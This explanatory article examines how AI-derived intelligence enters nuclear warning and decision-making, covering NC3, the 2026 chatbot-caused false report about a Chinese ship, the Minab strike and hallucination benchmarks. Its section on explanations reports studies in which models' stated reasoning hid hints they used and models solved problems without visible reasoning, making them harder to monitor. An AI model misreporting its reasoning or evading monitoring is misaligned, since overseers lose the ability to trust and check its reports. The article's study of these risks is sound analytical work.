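# Checking human and AI-derived intelligence separately before nuclear decisions

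## How intelligence reaches a nuclear decision

Intelligence is information that a government collects and assesses for its leaders to act on. In the nine nuclear-armed states, some of it bears on whether to use nuclear weapons, put them on alert, or hold back because an alarm is probably false. For most of the nuclear age, people wrote intelligence reports with help from radars, satellites and conventional software. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now sort, translate and summarise some of the material, and they make different mistakes from human informants and analysts. One proposed response is to check the two kinds of evidence separately. Officials would record which parts people produced and which parts an AI system shaped, test each with suitable methods, and tell the leader which is which.

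The proposal concerns the evidence behind a decision, while public debate has mostly concerned the decision itself. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But a president with that control can still order their use because of a wrong report. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argues that the agreement is welcome but hides the harder problem that AI may create false confidence in the information that shapes a leader's picture of events. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to surveillance footage.

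### From collection to the leader

Strategic warning is evidence, gathered over days or months, that a rival may be preparing a nuclear attack. Tactical warning is evidence, received within minutes, that an attack has begun. Usage varies, and Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, apply "strategic warning" to all detection of a nuclear attack, including detection by missile sensors.

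Strategic warning begins with collection. Informants talk to case officers, intelligence services intercept messages and photograph missile bases from orbit, and analysts read newspapers and shipping records. Most of this material needs processing before it is usable, which means translating the intercepts, transcribing the recordings and labeling the vehicles in the photographs. Analysts then compare the material with what they already know, judge how far to trust it and write an assessment. Senior officials edit the assessment, often merge it with others, and brief the leader. By then, half a dozen people may have handled a source's original words.

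Tactical warning takes a shorter and more mechanical route. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American version. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground-based radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Software compares the readings with known signs of a launch, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, and generates an alert when they cross preset thresholds. Saltini and colleagues stress that it does so only if at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Under this rule, known as dual phenomenology, the two sensors must work on different physical principles, as infrared and radar do. The alert goes to centres such as the National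 Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where senior officials check it against further data before deciding what to do next.

The two routes meet before the leader hears anything. When sensors report a launch, decision-support software computes trajectories, likely impact points and the time remaining, and analytical tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine. Slow intelligence therefore affects how officers interpret a fast alarm. Officers who have read for three weeks that a rival is dispersing its mobile launchers will more readily believe an ambiguous radar track. An error in a strategic assessment can go unnoticed for weeks, then mislead officers in the few minutes they have to judge an alarm. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military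 context needed to judge whether it is a genuine threat.

### Deterrence and the pressure to act early

Nuclear deterrence is the strategy of preventing an attack by ensuring that any attacker would suffer unacceptable damage in return. It requires a country to be able to strike back after being attacked, which strategists call second-strike capability. Submarines at sea and mobile launchers on land provide much of this capability because they are hard to find.

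Crisis stability means that neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first. It depends on what leaders believe as much as on the weapons they have. A leader who is confident that enough weapons will survive an attack can wait and check a frightening report, but one who fears losing them has a reason to launch early. A rival who guesses this then has a reason to launch early too.

Launch on warning is a posture of launching when sensors detect an attack, before it lands. An attacker knows the positions of fixed silos in advance, so launching early saves the missiles in them, but it means acting before any explosion has confirmed the alarm. Shanahan notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide under this posture, while in other situations they may have days or weeks. Those slower cases deserve at least as much attention, since they leave time to ask where a report came from.

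### NC3 and the systems outside it

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the systems, people and procedures through which leaders receive warning and give nuclear orders. According to Cortino and Murphy, the American system has over 250 components, including satellites, radars, airborne command posts and undersea cables. The United States built it piece by piece over decades, and much of it is antiquated. It must meet two competing demands, which officials call the "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without a presidential order.

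The Pentagon divides the work into five functions:

- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information on friendly and adversary forces, emerging nuclear powers and other events of interest.
- Planning is the preparation and revision of plans for using nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making is the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
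- Force direction is the execution of the decision, including an order to stop, and the prevention of unauthorised use.
- Force management is the assignment, training and maintenance that keep the forces ready.

The wording of the list varies. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) records that in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review the Pentagon put "detection, warning, and attack characterization" first on its list and renamed planning "adaptive nuclear planning". In either version, intelligence enters mainly at the start, and a mistake made there carries over into the plans and consultations that follow.

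Situation monitoring is also where NC3 has no clear boundary. Cortino and Murphy list its inputs as sensor data, the assessments of commanders in the field, classified intelligence and open sources. Many of the people who supply those inputs do not work in NC3. An analyst's report on a rival's warships, written for the conventional fleet, may end up in a nuclear briefing months later. Some NC3 systems serve only the nuclear mission, but most also support conventional operations, according to a 2015 US Government Accountability Office document that Saltini and colleagues quote.

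Shanahan concludes that a government could keep AI out of every NC3 system it owns and still give its president evidence shaped by AI. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could do so. A computer-vision model that labels objects in drone footage can therefore affect a nuclear decision from outside NC3. So can a large language model (LLM), which produces text from patterns learned in very large amounts of text, when military staff use it to frame a problem. The leader may never learn that AI was involved.

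### Human-produced and AI-derived intelligence

Human-produced intelligence is a report or assessment that people collected and wrote without AI shaping its content. The category is wider than HUMINT, the intelligence services' term for reporting from human informants. It also includes, for example, the written conclusions of an analyst who studies satellite photographs by eye. AI-derived intelligence is a report or assessment whose content an AI system produced or materially shaped. This includes an alert that rests on a sensor classifier, a trained model that labels sensor data as "missile" or "not a missile". Using AI only to correct a report's spelling does not make the report AI-derived.

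Most intelligence products mix human and AI-derived material. Suppose an informant in a rival's missile force tells a case officer, in the informant's own language, that his brigade "might be sent out" at the weekend. He says he heard this from a driver. The officer records the words exactly, but a translation model renders them as "will be sent out". An LLM then condenses this report and eleven others into one paragraph, which omits the driver and says "sources expect missile units to deploy within days". A hurried analyst quotes the paragraph in a warning assessment under her own name.

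A person supplied the evidence and a person signed the assessment, but two details that would have made a reader cautious were lost in between. The informant had doubts, and his source was second-hand. The assessment is AI-derived by the definition above, but that label alone would not help the leader much. Anyone checking the assessment needs to know both how reliable the informant is and what the software did to his words.

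Human and AI-derived intelligence also mix, less visibly, when a model selects what an analyst reads. If a model ranks ten thousand intercepts and an analyst reads the top fifty, the ranking determines which ones she never sees, even if she writes every word of her report herself.

### AI in warning and intelligence in late 2026

Officials, contractors and analysts tend to use the same terms for equipment in service, prototypes and capabilities that are still only hoped for, so each claim about AI in this field needs to be checked against the evidence for it. Nearly all the public evidence is American.

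Missile warning has long been partly automated. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe systems that apply fixed rules to satellite and radar data, identify a launch and its trajectory, and pass the result to human operators for validation. Nuclear planners have favoured such deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, because they can predict and verify its behaviour. Newer tools now work alongside it. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, has one called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape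 and altitude. In November 2026, Agahi still described the software's benefits as conditional on its success.

In a call for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, asks companies for software that would merge live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The result must be available within five seconds of the data's arrival, and ideally within two. The unit also wants confidence scores, a record of where each piece of information came from and what was done to it, and output that both human operators and automated command-and-control workflows can use. Companies had until 24 September 2026 to reply, so the engine is still a plan. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space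 and missile threats*, presented it as a missile-defence project, and the unit's description mentions no nuclear mission. If a company builds it, however, sensor tracks and written intelligence could already be merged when they reach an operator.

The evidence of actual use is firmer for intelligence analysis. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI to support analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Agahi adds that the military used it to identify potential targets, which significantly reduced targeting time. She warns against relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence, citing the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

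These were conventional operations. Closer to the nuclear mission, the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" in analysing and interpreting large streams of data (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). The remark officially confirms that the command uses AI, but it doesn't show which data and models the commander meant or whether any of the output enters an attack warning.

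Decision support, the software that helps commanders understand a situation and compare responses, is further from confirmed use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that the military was developing AI-enabled tools for it. In November he said that if a president asked how to carry out an order, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (TWZ, 2025) reports that he envisioned AI handling surveillance products and tracking the status of his forces. Developers of decision-support tools for conventional warfare also aim for speed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one that relies on AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision.

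Analysts disagree on whether AI has entered NC3 itself, partly because they mean different things by AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures, although he thought such integration was likely within a decade. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner wrote that AI had been part of nuclear systems for decades. The two accounts are compatible if Mishra and Reiner count older rule-based software as AI and Shanahan does not.

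As a claim about intentions, though, Shanahan's statement was too strong even when he made it. Cotton had told the Senate in March 2025 that there were opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (quoted in Hays). Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said at a symposium that year that AI had to be part of the next generation of NC3. He gave the example of using AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces.

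Accounts published since then suggest that AI adoption has been slow and mostly in supporting roles. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, while work continued on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, Isabelle Williams wrote that AI was already supporting intelligence analysis, targeting and decision-making across the nuclear enterprise, but she named no system.

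Saltini and colleagues had gone further in July 2025, saying it was highly likely that cutting-edge AI was being integrated into NC3. They inferred this from official statements and from AI companies' work with American nuclear laboratories. They also expected one naval data link to use AI, although its manufacturer does not mention it. Because much of NC3 is classified, their conclusion is an informed guess. None of these writers identifies a machine-learning system that issues attack warnings without human review or takes part in a launch decision.

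There is even less evidence about the other nuclear states. China has a simpler NC3 with no Cold War hardware to refit. Saltini and colleagues think this allows it to deploy new technology quickly, which is a reason to expect adoption but doesn't show that it has happened. Shanahan adds that in some of these states the line between nuclear and ordinary military systems is even more blurred than in the United States.

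## The 2026 report of nuclear parts on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an American military analyst wrote in an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders made plans to intercept it. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and found that its central claim had come from an AI chatbot and was wrong. They called off the operation.

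*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN exclusive, made the incident public on 18 September 2026. The incident is a rare public case in which AI-derived intelligence nearly led to the use of force against a nuclear-armed rival.

### Four anonymous sources

Everything known about the episode comes from four unnamed people whom CNN described as familiar with it. In the passages of CNN's article reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military planes were in the air. Only one source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is a judgement about how China would have reacted. CNN wrote more mildly that an operation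 against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict.

The military has neither confirmed nor denied the story in public. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that US Special Operations Command Pacific (SOCPAC) and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The news agency AFP contacted US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, but had received no reply when The Straits Times published its story as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Commands often decline to discuss classified operations, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

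Other outlets soon repeated the account, but they were summarising CNN and had no witnesses of their own. Some details changed in the retelling. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, published within a day, says a special operations analyst discovered the error, whereas CNN reported that the analyst made it and other officials discovered it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds, without giving a source, that the ship continued on its voyage. Anyone who treated these articles as separate confirmations would have counted the same four people several times.

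### From the chatbot to the boarding party

The analyst started with intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list) and asked a chatbot about it. In Schuler's summary, the system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications), then produced its conclusion about the cargo. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, describes the analyst as using the chatbot to combine the two. The difference would matter to an investigator. If the analyst pasted in the intercepts, a log of the conversation would contain everything the model was given. If the software fetched them from a database, the investigator would also need to know what the search returned and what it missed.

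CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A government system is plausible because a memo announcing the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy promised leading models to three million personnel "at all classification levels". Typing classified intercepts into a public chatbot would have been a security breach as well as an analytical mistake.

The wording of the analyst's question is also unknown. "What is this ship carrying?" is neutral. The answer to "Could any of this cargo be used in a nuclear weapons programme?" might be yes even if the cargo list showed only ordinary industrial pumps, and a careless reader could then take "could be used" to mean "is used".

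CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is also unclear what kind of error the model made. The model may have invented the nuclear components, as The Maritime Executive assumes, or it may have misread a real entry, since many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. CNN's phrase, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material", fits either explanation. Both errors count as hallucination, a false statement that an AI model presents as fact, but different checks would expose them. If the model invented the parts, anyone who opened the manifest would have found nothing to support the claim. If it misread an entry, the manifest might have seemed to support the claim, and only someone who knew the goods would have spotted the mistake.

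Next, according to CNN, the analyst had AI write up the chatbot's answer in the usual format for military intelligence. This added no evidence, but it made the claim appear to come from an analyst who had weighed the sources. An officer who saw the same claim in a chat window would have known that a chatbot wrote it. The Maritime Executive describes the report as "formatted like any other", and Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product.

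The report's readers apparently did not know that AI was involved, since officials discovered this only when they dug into the report just before the operation. The report is not public, so it is unclear whether it had no note on AI use or had one that everyone overlooked. It is also unclear whether the analyst stated a level of confidence or quoted the manifest so that readers could compare it with the conclusion.

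Even less is public about how the report was distributed. Three senators who later asked for an investigation said SOCPAC disseminated it. SOCPAC covers Asia and the Pacific, but the ship was in Central Command's area. SOCPAC may have been interested because the ship was Chinese, but the published accounts do not confirm this. The person who released the report has not been publicly identified, nor has the person with authority over ships or aircraft who ordered the preparations. It is also unclear whether a supervisor compared the draft with the underlying intelligence, whether anyone asked another agency for its view, how many days passed, and whether the president knew of the plan.

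Officials discovered the problem simply by going back to the underlying intelligence. The most important gap in the story is why they did so at that moment. If the military requires such a review before every boarding, then a safeguard worked, although very late. If one officer happened to feel uneasy, nothing in the procedure would make the same discovery likely next time.

CNN's reporting gives reasons to doubt that a dependable safeguard existed. Its sources said that comparable errors had happened before. It also reported that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The Pentagon's general principles do require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. Officials traced this claim to a chatbot, but only after the planes had taken off.

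The false information about the ship came from an American analyst using a chatbot, whereas senior officers had been thinking mainly about false information planted by an enemy. In August 2026, after the near-boarding and before CNN's story, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu that faster AI-enabled intelligence was enabling missions that would once have been impossible. He also said that malign actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026).

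### How close this was to a nuclear decision

The report concerned nuclear material and a ship from a nuclear-armed country, but there is no indication that anyone considered using nuclear weapons. Commanders were deciding whether to board a merchant vessel. They had time to plan the operation, launch aircraft and still re-examine the evidence, whereas a leader facing a missile alarm might have only minutes. No public account describes the report as part of NC3.

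The case is most relevant to strategic warning, which depends on written reports of this kind, and has little bearing on tactical warning. A false claim that a rival was moving warheads could pass in the same way from a chatbot's answer into a properly formatted report, and then to a commander who does not know how the analyst reached the conclusion.

One failure also isn't enough to calculate an error rate, and nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports the military circulated that spring or how many were right. Human-produced intelligence has failed in a similar way. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none.

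### The strike on the school in Minab

The other disputed case from the same war is the missile strike of 28 February 2026 on the elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Agahi gives a figure of at least 123 children killed, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children and no total death toll. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible.

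Accounts of the cause differ more than the casualty figures do. Agahi blames unverified AI assessments. The three senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. The *Los Angeles Times*, whose reporting The Decoder summarises, reported that investigators had identified a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data as the two central failures.

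The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the warning never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times later, but nobody updated the database. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery used was seven years old.

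The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies.

The campaign certainly used AI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside the contractor Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, or about one every minute and a half. The Decoder does not say that the school was among them. If the software proposed the building based on the old database entry, Agahi, the senators and the *Los Angeles Times* are describing parts of one failure. If planners took the building from an existing target list, AI may have done little more than speed up the campaign. Stale data is the best-supported cause, because the senators and the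 newspaper both point to it, while AI's role remains unproven.

Speed still affects whether anyone had time to check the intelligence. American targeting doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed targets before the operations against Iran, but it is unclear whether it used that step. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Shanahan told the newspaper there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected profession and said that by 2017 he could barely find staff for it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a hearing in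 Washington two days before CNN's story.

The two cases call for different remedies. A model produced the false claim about the ship, and people found the error by returning to the evidence. In the school case, the people choosing targets never saw the correct information, which a person had recorded more than six years earlier. To catch that mistake, a reader would have needed the date of the imagery and a link to the analyst's note, and marking the Minab target "AI-derived" would not have revealed it. More automation might even have helped. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person.

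### The senators' letter

Within days of CNN's report, three Democratic senators asked for investigations of both cases. They were Mark Warner and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate Intelligence and Armed Services Committees, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds defence. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. They requested unrestricted access for the inspectors general (the agencies' internal watchdogs) and greater public disclosure of the findings. They also asked whether other significant failures involving AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed.

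The senators blamed policy as well as individual mistakes. They criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on the use of AI in national security, and for a Pentagon strategy that in their view treats governance as an obstacle to faster adoption. Hegseth had promised in January to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials who favour the faster pace argue that the United States must not fall behind because it may one day have to fight China. Nobody has yet shown that the change of policy caused either failure, and the databases behind the Minab strike were in poor condition long before the policy changed.

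The senators argued that strong professional standards should keep every AI-generated error out of the intelligence that agencies circulate, especially when it might prompt military action against a nuclear-armed adversary. Taken literally, this is a stricter standard than human-produced intelligence has ever met. Their letter does not independently confirm the ship story. It cites "a public report" and refers only to "potential AI-hallucination", although all three senators sit on committees that handle classified material.

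The inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development had already announced, in June 2026, a comprehensive review of the war (Brest, 2026, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*). It is unclear whether that review will cover the use of AI. As of early December 2026, no inspector general appears to have published findings on the ship or on AI's role at Minab. If the command kept the chatbot's log, the manifest and the report's distribution list, they would answer most of the open questions about the ship.

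## Why AI-derived intelligence is harder to check

Officials exposed the false report about the Chinese ship by rechecking the underlying intelligence. They could do this because the claim was about cargo and a cargo list existed. Many claims that matter in a nuclear crisis have no such document to check them against. How thoroughly a checker can test those claims depends partly on whether they came from a person, a sensor classifier or an LLM.

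### What a checker can ask

Intelligence services have an established routine for checking informants. Suppose a man in a rival's missile force reports that his brigade might be sent out at the weekend. His case officer asks whether he has access, meaning whether he could have seen or heard what he reports, and learns that he heard it secondhand from a driver. She asks why he is talking, since a man who wants money and a man under orders from his own security service will distort a story differently. She checks whether his earlier reports proved accurate. Then she interviews him again, starting from a different point in the story, because an invented story is hard to retell in a different order.

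A checker can ask versions of these questions about software, but their meaning shifts.

| | Informant's report | Classifier's alert | LLM's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Could he have seen or heard it? | What did the sensor record, and in what conditions? | Which documents did the model receive, and does each sentence follow from one of them? |
| Motive | Who pays him, and who can threaten him? | None, though an enemy may have tampered with the data | None like a person's, though training and the wording of the question can tilt the answer |
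| Track record | Which earlier reports proved true? | How many false alarms and missed launches, in tests and in service? | How did this exact version score on similar tasks? |
| Second interview | Does the story hold from another angle? | The same data normally give the same label, so only new data help | Does the answer survive a rerun and a reworded question? |

The classifier is the simplest of the three to examine because its output is one label with a score, so engineers can count its errors. An LLM's assessment is harder to examine because it reads like a person's work, and readers may be tempted to treat it as testimony. If an officer asks a model whether it is sure, the model produces its reply by the same process as its first answer. When questioned this way, models sometimes abandon a correct answer and sometimes defend a wrong one with new details. Those details may also be invented,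 whereas new details from an informant would give the officer something to investigate.

### How a model comes to state falsehoods

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until those choices resemble an enormous body of text. On a well-documented subject, the likely sentence is usually true. Where evidence is lacking, the model still produces a plausible sentence, such as one with a realistic part number or a date in about the right month, and the guesses read the same as the rest of the text. Further training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", but many tests score that answer no better than a wrong one, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

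Researchers divide hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the documents or instructions the user supplied (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026). Anyone with that material can find a faithfulness error by reading it, but finding a factuality error takes independent evidence. Saltini's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) points out that a vision model may similarly detect an object that is not in the picture, and that AI may also miss a real threat.

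The company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published in November, reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Other models have far lower rates. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Google model's 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

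Suppose two models, with rates of 59% and 4.2%, each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first answers 295 of the remaining questions wrongly and declines to answer 205, so 37% of its 795 answers are false. The second answers 21 wrongly and declines to answer 479, so about 4% of its 521 answers are false. A checker could rely far more on the second model's answers, even though both models answer the same number correctly. But a hurried staff may dislike having 479 questions left unanswered.

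These questions test recall, but an analyst usually gives the model documents to work from, so the rates don't predict how often a model misreads an intercept. Omission may be the more relevant weakness in summaries. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's general index, but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software code because it left out key facts more often. A checker who compares a summary with its sources sentence by sentence can easily miss an omission, since every sentence that remains is true. The paragraph that dropped the driver from the informant's story would pass such a check.

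As in the ship report, polish is a poor guide to accuracy, because the model with the best presentation may not produce the best analysis. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) includes a test built on simulated office projects with thousands of source files. The older GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on presentation, but GPT-6 Astra produced better analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate on the factual test was 92%.

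Court cases give some idea of how such errors spread among professionals who ought to check. According to Voss, a public tracker had counted 1,598 US cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court order imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The opposing side in a court case has every reason to look up the citations, but a secret intelligence report has few readers, and normally none of them is trying to prove it wrong.

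### Confidence that means little

An analyst is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims they call 80% likely turn out to be true. An LLM can write "we assess with high confidence" simply because intelligence reports often contain the phrase. Models also assign internal probabilities to their possible answers. These can be more informative than the wording, but later training can make them less well calibrated. In OpenAI's 2023 tests, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before the last stage of training and noticeably less well afterwards.

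Testers have begun to score confidence directly. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) released the second version of the Decision Index, a benchmark that scores each answer from 0 to 100. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below. The model's confidence moves the score within each half, so a confident wrong answer scores lower than a hesitant wrong one. The three leading models, all built to make this kind of choice, scored 73, 73 and 72. Because the score mixes knowledge with calibration, readers cannot tell from a 73 how far to trust a model's stated probability of 90%.

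One part of the index uses 120 questions to test whether a model's probabilities stay consistent when the options are reordered, the labels are swapped or a yes/no question is negated. An officer could check a report about a ship in a similar way, by asking the model what the ship carries and then, in a separate conversation, what evidence there is that the cargo is harmless. If the answer changes with the wording, it is weak evidence about the cargo.

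Agreement between reruns is weaker evidence than it looks. It catches inventions that vary from one attempt to the next, but a model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it every time. Disagreement is more useful, and there is still plenty of it. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered questions about scientific images, with three attempts at each of 161 tasks. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got all three attempts right on 103 tasks. Longer inspection didn't reliably help: Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although the Claude model used its tools 3.6 times as often per task. A log that shows a model enlarging a satellite photograph twenty times should therefore reassure nobody. (The test used scientific images, and satellite photographs may be easier or harder.)

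### Explanations and proofs

A person can at least try to explain an assessment when a leader questions it, but a model's reasoning is harder to trace because of how the model is built. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that an engineer can in principle follow conventional software from input to output because people wrote each instruction. A trained model's rules lie in a vast set of numbers, which people generally cannot turn back into rules by inspecting them. Saltini adds that some techniques expose parts of the process but reduce performance, and that the lack of transparency matters most when time is short.

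A model will explain its answer on request, but the explanation is more text from the same process and may not describe how the model reached the answer. Anthropic researchers showed this in 2025 by tracing the internal activity of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One group of pathways estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

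A second Anthropic experiment that year tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers slipped a hint into multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but newer ones need to write out less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without visible reasoning that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

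People also misreport their own reasons, often sincerely, but the informant's explanation is still useful because it contains facts that can be checked. If he says he watched the launchers leave from the canteen window, someone can find out whether the canteen has a window on that side. An officer can likewise use a model's explanation as a list of leads. If the model cites an intercept, the officer can read it and judge whether it supports the conclusion, however the model reached it.

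Mathematics is the extreme case of AI work that can be checked without trusting the model or understanding how it reached its answer. AI models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Some of these proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a program called a proof checker test every step against fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original theorem, but this is much less work than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

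No such checker exists for the sentence "the rival intends to attack by Friday". The same troop movements can fit an attack, an exercise or a bluff. The rival's leaders may not have decided yet, or may later change their minds. Even the outcome can mislead. A correct warning may lead the defender to raise its alert level, and if the attacker then calls off the attack, the warning will look like a false alarm. The essay in the *Texas National Security Review* states the general rule that a person can recognise bad output only by testing it against some known truth. The truth about a rival's intentions may not emerge for years, if ever.

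Success at problems with checkable answers transfers only partly to open-ended analysis, so the proofs do not show that models are ready to judge a rival's plans. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### Few real crises to learn from

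A trained model is most reliable on cases that resemble its training data. It normally still produces an output for a very different case, often with no sign that the case is unfamiliar. This is a serious limitation in nuclear warning because nuclear attacks have hardly ever happened.

Dumbacher (2025) notes in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that there have been no nuclear attacks since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A warning model would therefore have to learn from missile tests and the tracking of objects in space, supplemented by synthetic data (artificial examples). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly notes that no training data exist for fighting a nuclear war.

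Real training data is scarcer for some events than for others. Countries launch hundreds of rockets into orbit each year, and satellites record their heat, so there are plenty of real examples for training a classifier to recognise a single launch. There are none of two hundred missiles rising at once from a country at war, with smoke over the launch sites and communications jammed. Designers fill that gap with synthetic examples based on their assumptions about how an attack would look. If those assumptions are wrong, the model may do very well in tests that rely on them and then fail in a real attack.

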